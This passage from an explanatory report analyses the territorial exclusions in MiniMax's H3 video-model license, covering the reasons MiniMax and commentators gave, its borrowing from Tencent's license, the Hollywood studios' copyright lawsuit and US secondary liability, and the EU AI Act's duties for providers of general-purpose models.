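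The company also gets some legal protection that a licensee of the weights does not. Atlas Cloud reports that MiniMax agrees to defend API customers if a third party claims that their use of the platform infringes its patents or copyrights. The customer must notify MiniMax promptly, let it control the defense, help with the defense, be up to date with its fees and have stayed within the agreed scope of use. MiniMax caps what it will pay, and the agreement doesn't cover claims over trademarks or people's likenesses, which are obvious risks for advertising. To use the service, the customer must also let MiniMax use the customer's inputs and generated videos to develop and improve MiniMax's products. That condition may matter more than the territorial restrictions to an agency working with an unannounced product.

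The result changes if the US company follows the 2K workflow on the model card, because the middle step runs H3-Base on the company's own hardware. If that hardware is in the United States, the company has no permission for that step.

### Cases that depend on undefined words

The German firm keeps the files in Singapore, but its staff choose the prompts and start each job from Munich. If this counts as use in Singapore, the firm has permission and is a licensee. Section V.4 then forbids it to bring the clips to Germany, and probably to preview them in a browser in Munich. If it counts as use in Germany, the firm has no permission for that use, and its copy in Singapore may be unlicensed too. The arrangement works much better if staff in Singapore generate and review the clips for an audience outside the four territories. Renting the server in Frankfurt instead would be worse, since the weights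 would then be in Germany as well.

Atlas Cloud says without qualification that the Singapore studio's render is legal and the advertisement in Berlin is unauthorized. That seems right if the studio books the advertising space itself, because it is then displaying its own Output in Germany. It is less certain if a client receives the file in Singapore and books the space later, since the client has promised MiniMax nothing. "Unauthorized" is also slightly too strong, because MiniMax claims no rights over the clip and would be objecting to the studio's conduct.

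The studio can instead generate the German version through the API, which costs about 70 cents for five seconds at Atlas Cloud's August prices. The new clip won't match the old one exactly, and a studio that has fine-tuned H3 on its own characters can't reproduce that work through the standard API. For a simple product shot, though, regenerating the clip costs far less than a lawyer's opinion on V.4.

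The Indian company keeps its weights in India, but it delivers an Output to France whenever a customer there downloads a clip. V.2 also requires it to make its customers accept a ban that a customer in France would break immediately, so it cannot sensibly sign up customers there.

The license is harder to apply to customers whom the company has no reason to turn away, such as a subscriber from Mumbai who downloads a clip during a weekend in Paris, or a French customer who claims to live in Geneva. The company has probably done enough if its terms forbid such use and it acts when it notices, but this depends on the full wording of V.5. A license from Comfy would not help, because Comfy's licenses exclude running the model as a service for others. The company would need its own agreement with MiniMax, or MiniMax's permission to send requests from France to MiniMax's API.

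The Korean researcher's case depends first on where the clips came from. Running the weights in Seoul requires permission, and the quoted clauses contain no exemption for research. Publishing the resulting clips also displays Outputs in South Korea. If a colleague in Tokyo generated the clips and sent them to the researcher, the colleague has broken a promise to MiniMax by distributing them in Korea. The researcher, however, has not copied anything of MiniMax's or agreed to any terms. If the clips came from the API, the service terms apply.

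V.4's restriction on "results" probably doesn't cover a published table comparing H3's speed with that of its rivals, because the table contains no video. Sample clips on a project page are much closer to the wording. Switching to the newer H3-Image model would not help, since EconoTimes reported that its license has the same territorial limit.

A Hugging Face user asked MiniMax about nearly the same case, whether people in the excluded territories "need a formal license just to post research outputs". In the same message, the user complained that the application form was on an outside website. MiniMax promised to move the form to its own domain but did not answer the question about research.

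## What reasons did MiniMax and commentators give?

MiniMax has given two accounts of why the H3 license excludes the United States, the EU, the UK and South Korea. Its Q&A on the license cites changing regulation in all four places and, for the United States, a copyright lawsuit as well. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery filed that lawsuit against MiniMax in California in September 2025 (the studio lawsuit). A shorter statement from MiniMax's Ryan Lee gives the studio lawsuit as the only reason for the US exclusion and regulation as the reason for the other three.

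The shorter account fits the evidence better. Much of the H3 license appears to follow a Tencent license that already excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. MiniMax added only the United States, where the studios are suing it.

### The Q&A

MiniMax argues in the Q&A that video generators face more complex and faster-changing rules than models that produce text or code. New rules could affect them in four areas: the likenesses of real people, copyright, content safety and responsible deployment. The EU has begun to enforce its AI Act, MiniMax writes, but what the Act requires of video models in practice is still taking shape, and the UK and South Korea are similarly uncertain. (The heading of the first question asks why the license is "currently limited to" the four territories, which is the reverse of what it does.)

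The other half of the argument is that MiniMax can enforce protections for minors, copyright measures and content filters on its own servers but not on weights others have downloaded. The company says its main concern is this loss of control, not the existence of H3.

Losing control of the weights once they are released explains why MiniMax treats them differently from the API, but not why it chose these territories, since it loses control just as completely in Japan or Brazil, which aren't excluded. The choice must therefore rest on the argument about regulation, which doesn't fully explain it either. China has regulated AI-generated video since 2023 and has required labels on it since September 2025, yet it is in the Applicable Territory. MiniMax could answer that it already knows how to comply in China and is objecting to rules that are still changing, but the Q&A doesn't explain why many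 other countries that are still writing AI rules aren't excluded too.

According to the Q&A, MiniMax could either hold back the weights until every jurisdiction had clear rules or release them immediately for a limited territory. It chose the second and describes the limit as "not yet", not "not ever". But MiniMax had other options, such as barring people from running H3 in the four territories without also barring Outputs made elsewhere. The Q&A doesn't mention the ban on Outputs.

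MiniMax also promises to keep reviewing the rules, keep the API available worldwide, listen to developers, and announce any license change instead of making "silent updates". Atlas Cloud reports that the license describes the territorial scope as under continuous review. These promises include no date or criteria for lifting the limit. When a developer on Hugging Face asked for "a realistic timeline", the reply was a link to the application form and the words "apply will auto get access".

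MiniMax has relaxed its license terms before. Its M2.7 license required written authorization for all commercial use. For M3, the next model, it dropped that requirement for products earning $20 million a year or less. In a discussion on M3's Hugging Face page, developers thanked the company for listening, and one credited Lee with working through the complaints with the legal team, though another wrote that the definition of commercial use was still ambiguous. The change makes "not yet" somewhat more believable. But MiniMax could make that change on its own, whereas it can't end the studio lawsuit or settle European regulation by itself.

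### The shorter statement

Lee said the exclusion of the United States "stems from our ongoing generative video copyright litigation". Lee didn't cite American AI regulation as a reason, although applicants must commit to controls that meet US legal and regulatory requirements. Lee attributed the exclusion of the EU, the UK and South Korea to changing rules on AI-generated video, and repeated that developers can deploy and modify weights independently.

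The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different things about how long the limit will last. If the lawsuit is the reason, MiniMax could open H3 to Americans after a settlement or a judgment, even if Congress and the states were still arguing about AI. A settlement would change little if the reason is regulation. The Q&A doesn't make clear which reason applies.

They also describe the purpose of the limit differently. MiniMax writes in the Q&A that the scope "is not about excluding specific countries or regions". That is hard to reconcile with the license's own term, "Excluded Territories", and Lee's word "carve-out" is a better description.

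### The lawsuit and geopolitics in the press

The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, covered the license on 5 August, and 박 summarized the article in Korean the same day. According to the summary, the article gives both regulation and copyright as reasons. It presents H3 as part of a trend in which Chinese AI companies, whatever their open-source strategy, are managing their licenses more tightly in major markets as lawsuits over training data and generated material pile up. The summary names no other company, though Tencent would have been a good example. It also quotes a MiniMax representative on likenesses, copyright and content safety in words very close to the Q&A's, so the quote is probably not independent evidence of the company's reasons.

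Two Chinese reports blame the studios. The first, written by the technology site 快科技 and carried by 凤凰网科技 on 3 August, has a headline calling the exclusion the Americans' own fault. It argues that the real reason is much less conspiratorial than many people think. The second, *由于版权问题，MiniMax H3被迫取消欧美地区开源*, appeared a day later on the computer trade site 电脑商情在线 (2026). It rejects a geopolitical motive and calls the restriction a defensive measure to keep MiniMax's position in the American court from getting worse.

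Both reports rely on a post by Lee on X. The point about MiniMax's position in court goes beyond what they quote from him, so it seems to be the trade site's own inference, though a plausible one. Neither report explains why a lawsuit in California would lead MiniMax to exclude South Korea. The trade site's headline attributes the loss of the European release to copyright, but Lee gave a different reason for Europe.

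The reports are probably right that geopolitics was not the reason for the exclusions, but MiniMax's own conduct is better evidence of this than Lee's post. The company sells API access to American customers, published the weights on an American website, and released M3 two months earlier with no territorial limit. A company trying to deny its technology to the United States would not have done any of these things. It would also have had little reason to exclude South Korea but not Japan, another close American ally.

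There is no sign that Beijing, rather than MiniMax, wanted to keep H3 from Americans, as another version of the theory holds. On 25 October, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported that an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV had said AI companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual" under China's export controls. The statement came almost three months after the H3 license, so it is only weak evidence about what officials wanted in August.

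### A commercial motive

Nobody seems to have argued in detail that MiniMax chose the four territories to make money, but most of the argument can be built from 江's 10 September essay on Chinese AI companies abroad. 江 argues that open licenses are becoming a way to charge. Once a company releases its weights, the revenue goes to whoever owns the servers that run them, so a company that wants a share has to include a restriction in the license beforehand.

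江 compares three companies. Zhipu could release GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT license, an open-source license with almost no conditions, because its own platform and API brought in 86.5 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year. Moonshot AI requires companies that earn more than $20 million a year from selling hosted models to sign a separate agreement before they use its Kimi K3 commercially, and is reportedly asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of the resulting revenue. MiniMax's M3 license also has a $20 million threshold, but it applies to the revenue of products that use the model. 江 estimates that foreign customers account for about 60 percent of MiniMax's revenue overall and 73 percent for 2025.

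江's argument is about revenue thresholds, so applying it to a territorial limit requires a further inference. Under the H3 license, an American or European cloud company of any size needs an agreement with MiniMax before it can host the model in its home market. The exclusion therefore lets MiniMax control who hosts the model in several of the world's richest markets, without the $20 million exemption.

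Comfy, MiniMax's only official reseller, sells H3 licenses in a way that provides some support for this reading. Its help page describes the number of users, the model versions and the kinds of business that each license covers, but doesn't mention the compliance controls that MiniMax says people in the four territories must have in place. The contracts may well include them, since a help page written to attract buyers wouldn't necessarily mention them. Still, a buyer reading the page would think that the main condition for using H3 was paying for it.

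The commercial motive doesn't explain the list well, though. Japan, Canada, Australia and Switzerland are rich too, and MiniMax left all of them in the Applicable Territory. The exclusion also covers hobbyists and students, who would have paid nothing, and MiniMax offers them an application form rather than a price. The revenue threshold already let MiniMax charge large foreign companies everywhere. MiniMax more likely chose the excluded places for legal reasons and then found it could sell licenses to people there.

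### MiniMax's other licenses

MiniMax's license for M3, a model that can take in images and video but produces text, is consistent with the company's claim that video generation raises legal problems that text and code do not. The license grants permission to "any person obtaining a copy" and contains no territorial clause. Its conditions concern commercial use and prohibited uses, such as military work and harming children. MiniMax released M3 in June 2026, nine months after the studios sued, so neither the lawsuit nor the EU's AI Act made it withdraw all its open models from these markets.

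According to EconoTimes, the license for H3-Image has the same four exclusions. The Q&A's explanation is about video, while H3-Image generates and edits still pictures, but the underlying worries still apply because a still picture can also show a real person or a Marvel character. MiniMax built H3-Image on top of H3, so it may also have reused the license because that was easier. The company applied the limit to the new model in November, about three months after promising to reassess it.

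Music 3, a music generator that MiniMax released in August, could be the most informative case, because music also raises copyright and likeness questions. Record companies sued the makers of two American music generators, Suno and Udio, in 2024, and a cloned voice can be as recognizable as a face. If MiniMax released Music 3 everywhere, its concern is with pictures and video rather than generated media in general.

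Comfy's summary of the Music 3 license suggests that the license has no territorial limit. It mentions free commercial use below $20 million in yearly revenue and duties to credit MiniMax and maintain safeguards, but no restriction by country. However, the same help page also omits H3's territorial limit, which certainly exists, even though Comfy sells licenses for both models. This makes the omission for Music 3 hard to rely on. Music 3 is therefore much weaker evidence than M3, whose license is short enough to check line by line.

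### Meta's and Tencent's clauses

Other companies had excluded territories from open-weight licenses before MiniMax did. Meta's 2024 use policy for Llama 3.2 withholds rights in the multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction doesn't apply to people who only use a product containing one of these models. Meta left the text-only Llama 3.2 models available in the EU.

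Meta, a large American company, also thought the EU risky for some open models and, like MiniMax, drew a line by type of model. But Meta's models produce text, so Meta can't have been worried about generated video. Its clause also depends on where a person lives or a company is based, while MiniMax's depends on where the use takes place. And Meta exempts users of finished products, which is close to the opposite of MiniMax's ban on Outputs.

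The Tencent license is a much closer match. Tencent (2025), the Chinese internet company behind WeChat, released its image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0 in September 2025 under terms that do not apply to the EU, the UK and South Korea, according to a notice in capital letters at the top of the license. The license does cover the United States. The table compares its wording with the clauses of the H3 license that Atlas Cloud quotes or describes.

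| Subject | Tencent's license | H3 license |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial ban | 5(c): no one may "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" the works, "Output or results" outside the Territory | V.4: the same five verbs in the same order, applied to the works and their "Outputs or results" |
| Rights in Outputs | 6(d): "Tencent claims no rights in Outputs You generate" | VI.4: "MiniMax claims no rights over the Outputs you generate" |
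| Improving other AI models | 5(b): forbidden | V.3: forbidden |
| First prohibited use | Exhibit A: use outside the Territory | Exhibit A: use outside the Applicable Territory |
| Optional credit | 3(c): "Powered by Tencent Hunyuan" and a blog post | III.3: "Powered by MiniMax H3" and a blog post |
| Disputes | 9: Hong Kong law and courts | IX: Hong Kong law and courts |

The two licenses are too similar for coincidence, and even their section numbers match, apart from the change to Roman numerals. MiniMax's lawyers almost certainly worked from Tencent's license or another based on it. However, Tencent requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to get a separate license, while MiniMax uses a revenue threshold and also requires commercial products to display the model's name.

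Borrowing of this kind is common, and MiniMax had done it before. An early MiniMax license required developers to display "Built with MiniMax AI" and to begin the names of models built with it with "MiniMax". Meta's Llama licenses contain the same two requirements, with "Llama" as the name. MiniMax's more recent licenses contained no precedent for the H3 exclusion. The M2.5 license of February 2026 granted rights worldwide under Singapore law.

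The Tencent text helps to explain the oddest feature of the H3 license, the ban on Outputs, which does little for MiniMax's stated concerns. Tencent's clause already covered "Output or results", so MiniMax may have inherited the ban without giving it much thought. (It may also have read the words, liked them and kept them.)

Tencent's list already included the EU, the UK and South Korea, so MiniMax's two accounts only need to explain the addition of the United States. MiniMax is a defendant in the studio lawsuit and Tencent isn't, which fits Lee's shorter statement. The Q&A's remark about changing American regulation explains little, since Tencent released an image generator in the United States in 2025 without apparent concern.

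This comparison is limited because Tencent's license is ten months older than MiniMax's, and American rules on generated media could have become more worrying in that time. A better comparison would be an open-weights video model released in the summer of 2026 by another Chinese company that no studio was suing. If its license covered the United States, regulation would be an even less likely reason for MiniMax's exclusion of the country.

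MiniMax's explanation is harder to assess for the EU, the UK and South Korea because the wording that excludes them comes from Tencent's license, which gives no reasons. That license's definition of the model covers language models and image, audio and 3D generators as well as video, so Tencent didn't write it only for video. MiniMax may have studied the rules in the three territories and agreed with Tencent's list, or it may have kept the list because removing a territory seemed riskier than leaving it in. In the second case, regulation would still be the reason for the exclusions, but the judgment would be mostly Tencent's.

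## How does the Hollywood lawsuit bear on the exclusion of the United States?

MiniMax gives the studio lawsuit as its reason for excluding the United States from the H3 license, but it has not explained how the exclusion would help it in court. The most plausible explanation, inferred from American copyright law, is that releasing the weights for US use would have given the studios new acts in the United States to sue over. The exclusion does not protect MiniMax from liability for the acts they have already sued over.

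### The complaint

Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and several of their subsidiaries filed the case on 16 September 2025 in the federal court for the Central District of California, which covers Los Angeles. There are twelve plaintiffs, according to IPWatchdog's *Disney and Others Allege Chinese AI Company's Copyright Infringement is 'Willful'* (2025). The defendants are a Shanghai company that does business as MiniMax and Nanonoble, the Singapore company that Atlas Cloud identifies as the licensor of H3. If Atlas Cloud is right, a US license would have come from a company the studios were already suing.

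The complaint concerns Hailuo AI, MiniMax's hosted service for making images and short videos. The studios filed it more than ten months before H3 came out, so the original version cannot cover H3. They allege that MiniMax copied their films and programs to train Hailuo, and that the service reproduces their characters. According to Claims Journal's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros Discovery Sue MiniMax for Copyright Infringement* (2025), the studios say a simple text prompt produces a downloadable picture or video of Darth Vader or the Minions.

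The advertising matters almost as much as the clips. MiniMax sold Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the case, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), describes advertisements on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram that featured the studios' superheroes, and paid partnerships with Instagram users who promoted similar content. The studios also say that they sent MiniMax a letter documenting the infringement and that MiniMax continued the service anyway.

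TMTPost's *MiniMax Faces Hollywood Lawsuit Amid Rapid Global Expansion, IPO Ambitions* reports that the studios want either MiniMax's profits from the infringement plus compensation for their losses, or statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work. It puts the possible total in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Even at the maximum rate, statutory damages would reach $200 million only if MiniMax had infringed more than 1,300 works. MiniMax could probably pay that much. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a cash balance of $1.32 billion at the end of June, and the company raised roughly $2 billion more in July.

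The studios have also asked for an injunction, which may be the bigger threat. TMTPost suggests that a permanent injunction could keep Hailuo out of the United States unless MiniMax rebuilt its models.

### The ruling of May 2026

In December 2025, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. threatened to dismiss the lawsuit because the studios had not formally delivered the complaint after 90 days. The studios replied that delivery in China and Singapore could take 8 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. MiniMax, which was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong that month, denied the allegations in its listing document.

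In April 2026 the defendants asked the court to throw the case out. They called it "entirely artificial", a phrase that Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al* quotes. They were probably referring to the sample images, since the studios' own lawyers had generated some of them. Loeb & Loeb list three arguments, and Blumenfeld rejected all of them on 22 May:

1. The defendants said that American courts had no jurisdiction over them. Blumenfeld found enough of a connection in an application to register MINIMAX as a US trademark.
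2. They said that the studios had not shown valid copyrights in the characters, as distinct from the films. Blumenfeld answered that copyright also protects sufficiently distinctive characters, and that the complaint identified dozens.
3. They said that neither the training nor the outputs amounted to infringement as the studios described it. Blumenfeld thought the samples plausibly showed that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted".

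The ruling does not establish that MiniMax infringed anything. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The finding on jurisdiction is also provisional. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes Blumenfeld as saying that the record contained "competing evidence", which he had to resolve in the studios' favor for now. Fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, was not among the three arguments, but it is likely to be central later, at least on training.

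The H3 license came ten weeks after the ruling. By then MiniMax knew it would have to fight the case on its merits in California. This makes the lawsuit a more believable reason for the exclusion than it would have been in the winter, when the case was close to failing.

### The counterclaims and the state of the case

Nanonoble responded in June by suing the studios. It argues, according to MLex's *Nanonoble says it's shieled from movie studios' US copyright claims* (2026), that the studios' lawyers and investigators accepted Hailuo's terms of service when they signed in to collect evidence. Those terms forbid prompts and outputs that infringe copyright, and they require users to cover Nanonoble's losses from claims connected with their use. If the argument succeeded, the studios might have to reimburse Nanonoble for any damages they won.

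The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, which follows AI copyright cases, knew of no earlier counterclaim like it. Its post *Disney seeks to invalidate Hailuo AI's Terms of Use in Disney's Answer* (2026) treats the number of defenses the studios raised as a sign that the counterclaims are serious. That seems a little generous to Nanonoble, since lawyers routinely plead every defense they have. In *AI Litigation Tracker*, Avery Williams, a lawyer at McKool Smith, describes the studios' answer as short and consisting mostly of denials that any contract existed.

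The H3 license contains a similar promise, but a studio investigator who downloads the weights in Los Angeles probably never becomes a licensee. For H3 in the United States, MiniMax has therefore given up much of the contractual protection that Nanonoble is relying on in court.

Williams's undated tracker, apparently from about August, describes the counterclaims as unresolved and reports no notable new filings. On 26 August MiniMax told investors, without naming the studios, that several intellectual property cases against its subsidiaries were continuing. It said it could not predict its chances or the likely damages, and so had set no money aside.

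It is unclear whether the studios have since amended the complaint to include H3, the court has set a trial date, or the parties have settled. The H3-Image license still excluded the United States in November, which is weak evidence that the dispute was unresolved then.

### Direct and secondary liability

Under American copyright law, someone who copies, adapts, distributes or publicly shows a protected work without permission or a defense such as fair use is a direct infringer. This is true even if they had no bad intent and did not know the work was protected.

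Secondary liability is legal responsibility for another person's infringement. It is contributory if the defendant helped or encouraged the infringer, and vicarious if the defendant profited from infringement it had the right and ability to stop.

In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, the US Supreme Court made contributory liability much harder to prove. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who shared songs illegally. A monitoring company had sent Cox more than 160,000 notices about these customers, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion.

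All nine justices sided with Cox. Under the majority's test, a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively induced the infringement or "sold a service tailored to infringement", according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The law professor Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority seemingly rejected an older standard, under which knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it was enough for liability.

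Before *Cox*, the studios could have argued that MiniMax knew Americans would make Darth Vader clips with H3 and gave them the means to do it. That argument no longer looks sufficient. H3 is not obviously tailored to infringement, because people can also use it to make product advertisements, landscapes and original characters, so the studios would have to show that MiniMax encouraged the infringing uses.

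They could do that for Hailuo. Robertson (2026) reported in *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal* that Nanonoble cited *Cox* within weeks of the decision. But Blumenfeld let the secondary claim proceed because the studios had alleged targeted advertising with their characters. The studios make a similar argument in their separate case against the image generator Midjourney. For H3, much would depend on how MiniMax promoted it. The studios might also point to the Hailuo advertisements as evidence of what MiniMax intended for its next video model.

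The table compares MiniMax's legal exposure under the two ways of offering H3 to Americans. The comparison is based on general rules, and no court has ruled on H3.

| Claim against MiniMax | Hosted API | Weights licensed for US use |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement through the clips | Plausible, because MiniMax's servers make the clip | Weak, because the user's own machine makes it |
| Direct infringement through the model | Weak, because customers never receive the model | Serious if the weights count as a copy of the films |
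| Contributory infringement | Depends on evidence that MiniMax encouraged infringement | The same |
| Vicarious infringement | Plausible, because MiniMax can filter requests and charges for them | Weak for free downloads, because MiniMax neither controls the use nor earns from it |

MiniMax says it worries about losing control, but that loss of control partly protects it under the rules on vicarious liability. Most of the table suggests that the API, which MiniMax kept open to Americans, is the riskier product. The main exception is the claim that the model itself is a copy.

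### What a US release could have added

A model that can draw a near-perfect Darth Vader must store something about him. If a court decided that the weights therefore contain a copy of the character, every download in the United States could count as distributing an infringing copy. Such distribution would be direct infringement, so *Cox* would be no defense.

Artists suing Stability AI have made a version of this argument about its downloadable image model, Stable Diffusion, and a California judge allowed it to proceed in 2024. Williams's tracker shows that the parties are still exchanging evidence. The theory is unsettled, and whether it applies to H3 would depend partly on how readily H3 reproduces the studios' characters.

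US copyright law generally does not apply to copying that takes place entirely abroad. AI Law Wiki's *Disney Enterprises v MiniMax*, a less dependable source than the legal press, reports that the defendants argued that American law did not cover training in China. If that is their position, distributing the trained model in the United States would have added to their risk by giving the studios a domestic act connected to the foreign training.

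A US release could also have raised the price of losing. The maximum of $150,000 per work applies only to willful infringement, and the ordinary ceiling is $30,000. The studios already say that MiniMax ignored their letter. Had it then licensed a more capable video model to Americans after losing its motion to dismiss, they would have had another example of it carrying on with full knowledge of the complaint. The exclusion lets MiniMax's lawyers argue that the company took the claims seriously. (The studios could try to use the same fact against it, as evidence that MiniMax knew a US release was likely to infringe.)

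Finally, weights are hard to recall. MiniMax could obey an injunction against the API the same day by cutting off American customers, but it could not retrieve copies of H3 that American developers had already downloaded. Some of those developers would have built products on the model, relying on its license.

MiniMax has not offered any of these explanations. The argument about distributing the model seems the strongest because, like the exclusion, it applies to the downloadable weights and not to the API. The argument about secondary liability would have been good in 2025, but *Cox* weakened it four months before the H3 license came out. MiniMax's lawyers may still have worried about secondary liability, since lower courts had only begun to apply the decision.

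### Where the exclusion gives little protection

The studios' existing claims concern how MiniMax trained and promoted Hailuo, which a license written in August 2026 cannot change. If MiniMax also copied their films to train H3, excluding Americans from the license would not undo that either.

The hosted API is a larger gap, because if an American customer uses it to make a clip of Wonder Woman, MiniMax's own servers produce the clip and MiniMax takes the payment. A company concerned only with its legal exposure would have closed the API to Americans first.

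MiniMax had an obvious reason to leave it open. Its developer platform and other business services, which also cover its text models, brought in 63.4 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Free downloads earn nothing directly, so excluding the United States from the license was a cheap precaution that MiniMax could take even if it expected little benefit.

The license also does not stop Americans from getting the files, which MiniMax posted on an American website. MiniMax can say that it never authorized anyone in Texas to use them, but the studios could reply that it still made them available there. In 2018 a federal appeals court in Washington held a Polish broadcaster liable for streaming programs from servers in Poland to viewers in the United States, where another company held the rights. Downloading a model differs from streaming a program, but the decision suggests that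 a court would consider where the material went as well as what the contract allowed. Blocking downloads from American network addresses would have supported MiniMax's position better than a clause in the license.

The lawsuit may also explain why the license bans showing H3 clips in the United States. If a licensee in Singapore showed an H3 clip of Spider-Man to viewers in Chicago, MiniMax could point out that it had forbidden this. But a ban on only infringing clips would have served that purpose just as well, and licensees could still have shown Americans non-infringing clips, such as a shoe advertisement made for a client.

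MiniMax also offers separate licenses to American applicants. Each license permits some US use that the exclusion otherwise rules out, but MiniMax knows who the licensee is and can refuse applicants whose plans Disney seems likely to object to.

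## How do the rules in the EU, the UK and South Korea bear on their exclusion?

MiniMax says it excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from the H3 license because regulation is changing. Its Hugging Face thread *Any License Question Ask here!*, which contains the Q&A, names four areas of concern but only one law, the EU's AI Act, and cites none of the Act's provisions.

The EU's rules fit this explanation best. Even there, the exclusion removes few of MiniMax's duties, because most of them begin once European customers can reach the model by any route, and the company still sells access to H3 through its API. The exclusion mainly helps MiniMax avoid responsibility for copies of H3 that run without its filters. It changes almost nothing in South Korea, and in the UK it is mostly a precaution about copyright.

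### When the AI Act covers a video model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission accepts that video models tend to have a narrower range than language models, but considers their output flexible enough to serve many tasks.

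H3 generates video from text, so the remaining question is how much computation its training took. No figure seems to be public, but a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a small piece of training data). With 33 billion parameters, H3 would cross the threshold at about 500 billion tokens. A short clip can be tens of thousands of tokens, so roughly ten million clips would be enough. A model of H3's quality almost certainly trained on more.

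The Act has a second tier for models with "systemic risk", whose providers must also assess dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. H3's own training probably used fewer, but the guidelines also count the operations used to train any existing weights that a developer integrates into a new model. H3 includes a text encoder taken from Qwen3-VL-32B. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens, which by the same rule of thumb comes to about 7 × 10^24 operations for a model of that size. If the encoder counts, H3 may be closer to the threshold than its own training would put it.

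The guidelines leave out models that do only one narrow job, even if their training passed the threshold. Examples include a model that only increases the resolution of images, which resembles the Nvidia-linked upscaler for H3, and a model that only generates music. MiniMax may therefore have none of these duties for Music 3, so a worldwide release of that model would be weaker evidence of why MiniMax restricted H3 than it first appears.

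### The provider's duties

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand it and meet their own duties
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training data
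- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

The copyright policy required by the EU AI Act is probably the hardest requirement for a video company to meet. EU law lets copyright owners reserve their works from commercial data mining, and the provider must identify and respect those reservations. The Act's preamble extends this to models trained outside the EU, so training H3 in China would not avoid the issue.

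MiniMax has already accepted at least some of these duties for another model, M3. Its *Terms & Policy* page links to a summary of M3's training data, which the company published to support customers who deploy its models in the EU or serve users there. It is unclear whether MiniMax has published one for H3. The M3 summary shows that MiniMax did not consider the paperwork alone a reason to keep an open-weight model out of Europe, though a summary of video data might attract more attention from film studios.

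### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models need not prepare either set of documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, because releasing a model under an open license reveals little about its training data.

H3 would not qualify even if MiniMax removed the territorial limit. The Commission requires that anyone be able to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, with few conditions beyond credit and similar terms for later copies. Its examples of disqualifying terms include having to get another license above a certain number of users, and it treats free use with payment above a certain scale as a way of making money from the model. Atlas Cloud describes a similar threshold in the H3 license, set at $20 million in revenue. The territorial limit is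 also an obstacle, because the Commission allows safety checks on people who want a model but not unfair discrimination by, for example, country of origin.

MiniMax therefore had little to gain in Europe from an open-source license. Such a license would have saved it some documentation and the cost of a representative, but the more sensitive duties would still have applied.

### Enforcement from 2 August 2026

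These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, which is also the date on the H3 license. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit is higher only when turnover exceeds €500 million, and MiniMax's 2025 turnover was far below that.

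The matching dates are probably a coincidence. On 31 July MiniMax promised to release the weights within days, and it did not restrict M3 when the same powers began to apply to that model. But once the weights have been downloaded, a recall order would be as hard to carry out as an American injunction.

### A developer that excludes the EU

The guidelines specifically address developers who keep a model out of the EU. The reasoning has four steps:

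1. A model enters the EU market when someone first supplies it there as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Offering an API counts, and so does uploading the model to a public site "for direct download on the Union market".
2. If the developer supplies the model to a company in the EU that builds it into a product, the developer is the model's provider.
3. If the developer supplies the model to a company outside the EU, and that company later sells a product containing it in the EU, the developer is normally still the provider.
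4. The developer avoids that result if it has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in products meant for the EU. The company that brings the model in then becomes the provider.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's account of the guidelines, gives the same interpretation of the last step. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

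The H3 license names the EU as an Excluded Territory. An Indian company that built H3 into an app and sold the app in France would break the license and could also become H3's provider under the AI Act. It would then have to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. In practice, only MiniMax could do this properly, because the Indian company would not have built the model or seen the data.

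The table applies the guidelines to five situations.

| Situation | Who is the provider of the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agency in Lyon uses MiniMax's API | MiniMax | Offering the API puts H3 on the EU market |
| A German firm gets a formal license and runs the weights in Munich | MiniMax | It has supplied the model to a company in the EU |
| An Indian company sells an app containing H3 in France | Probably the Indian company, if MiniMax's exclusion is effective | It brought an excluded model into the EU |
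| A developer in Osaka retrains H3 and releases the result in the EU | The developer, if the retraining used more than a third of H3's original training compute | The change is large enough to make the developer responsible for the modified model |
| A hobbyist in Lyon downloads the weights | Unclear | The license excludes the EU, but the public download page was open to people there |

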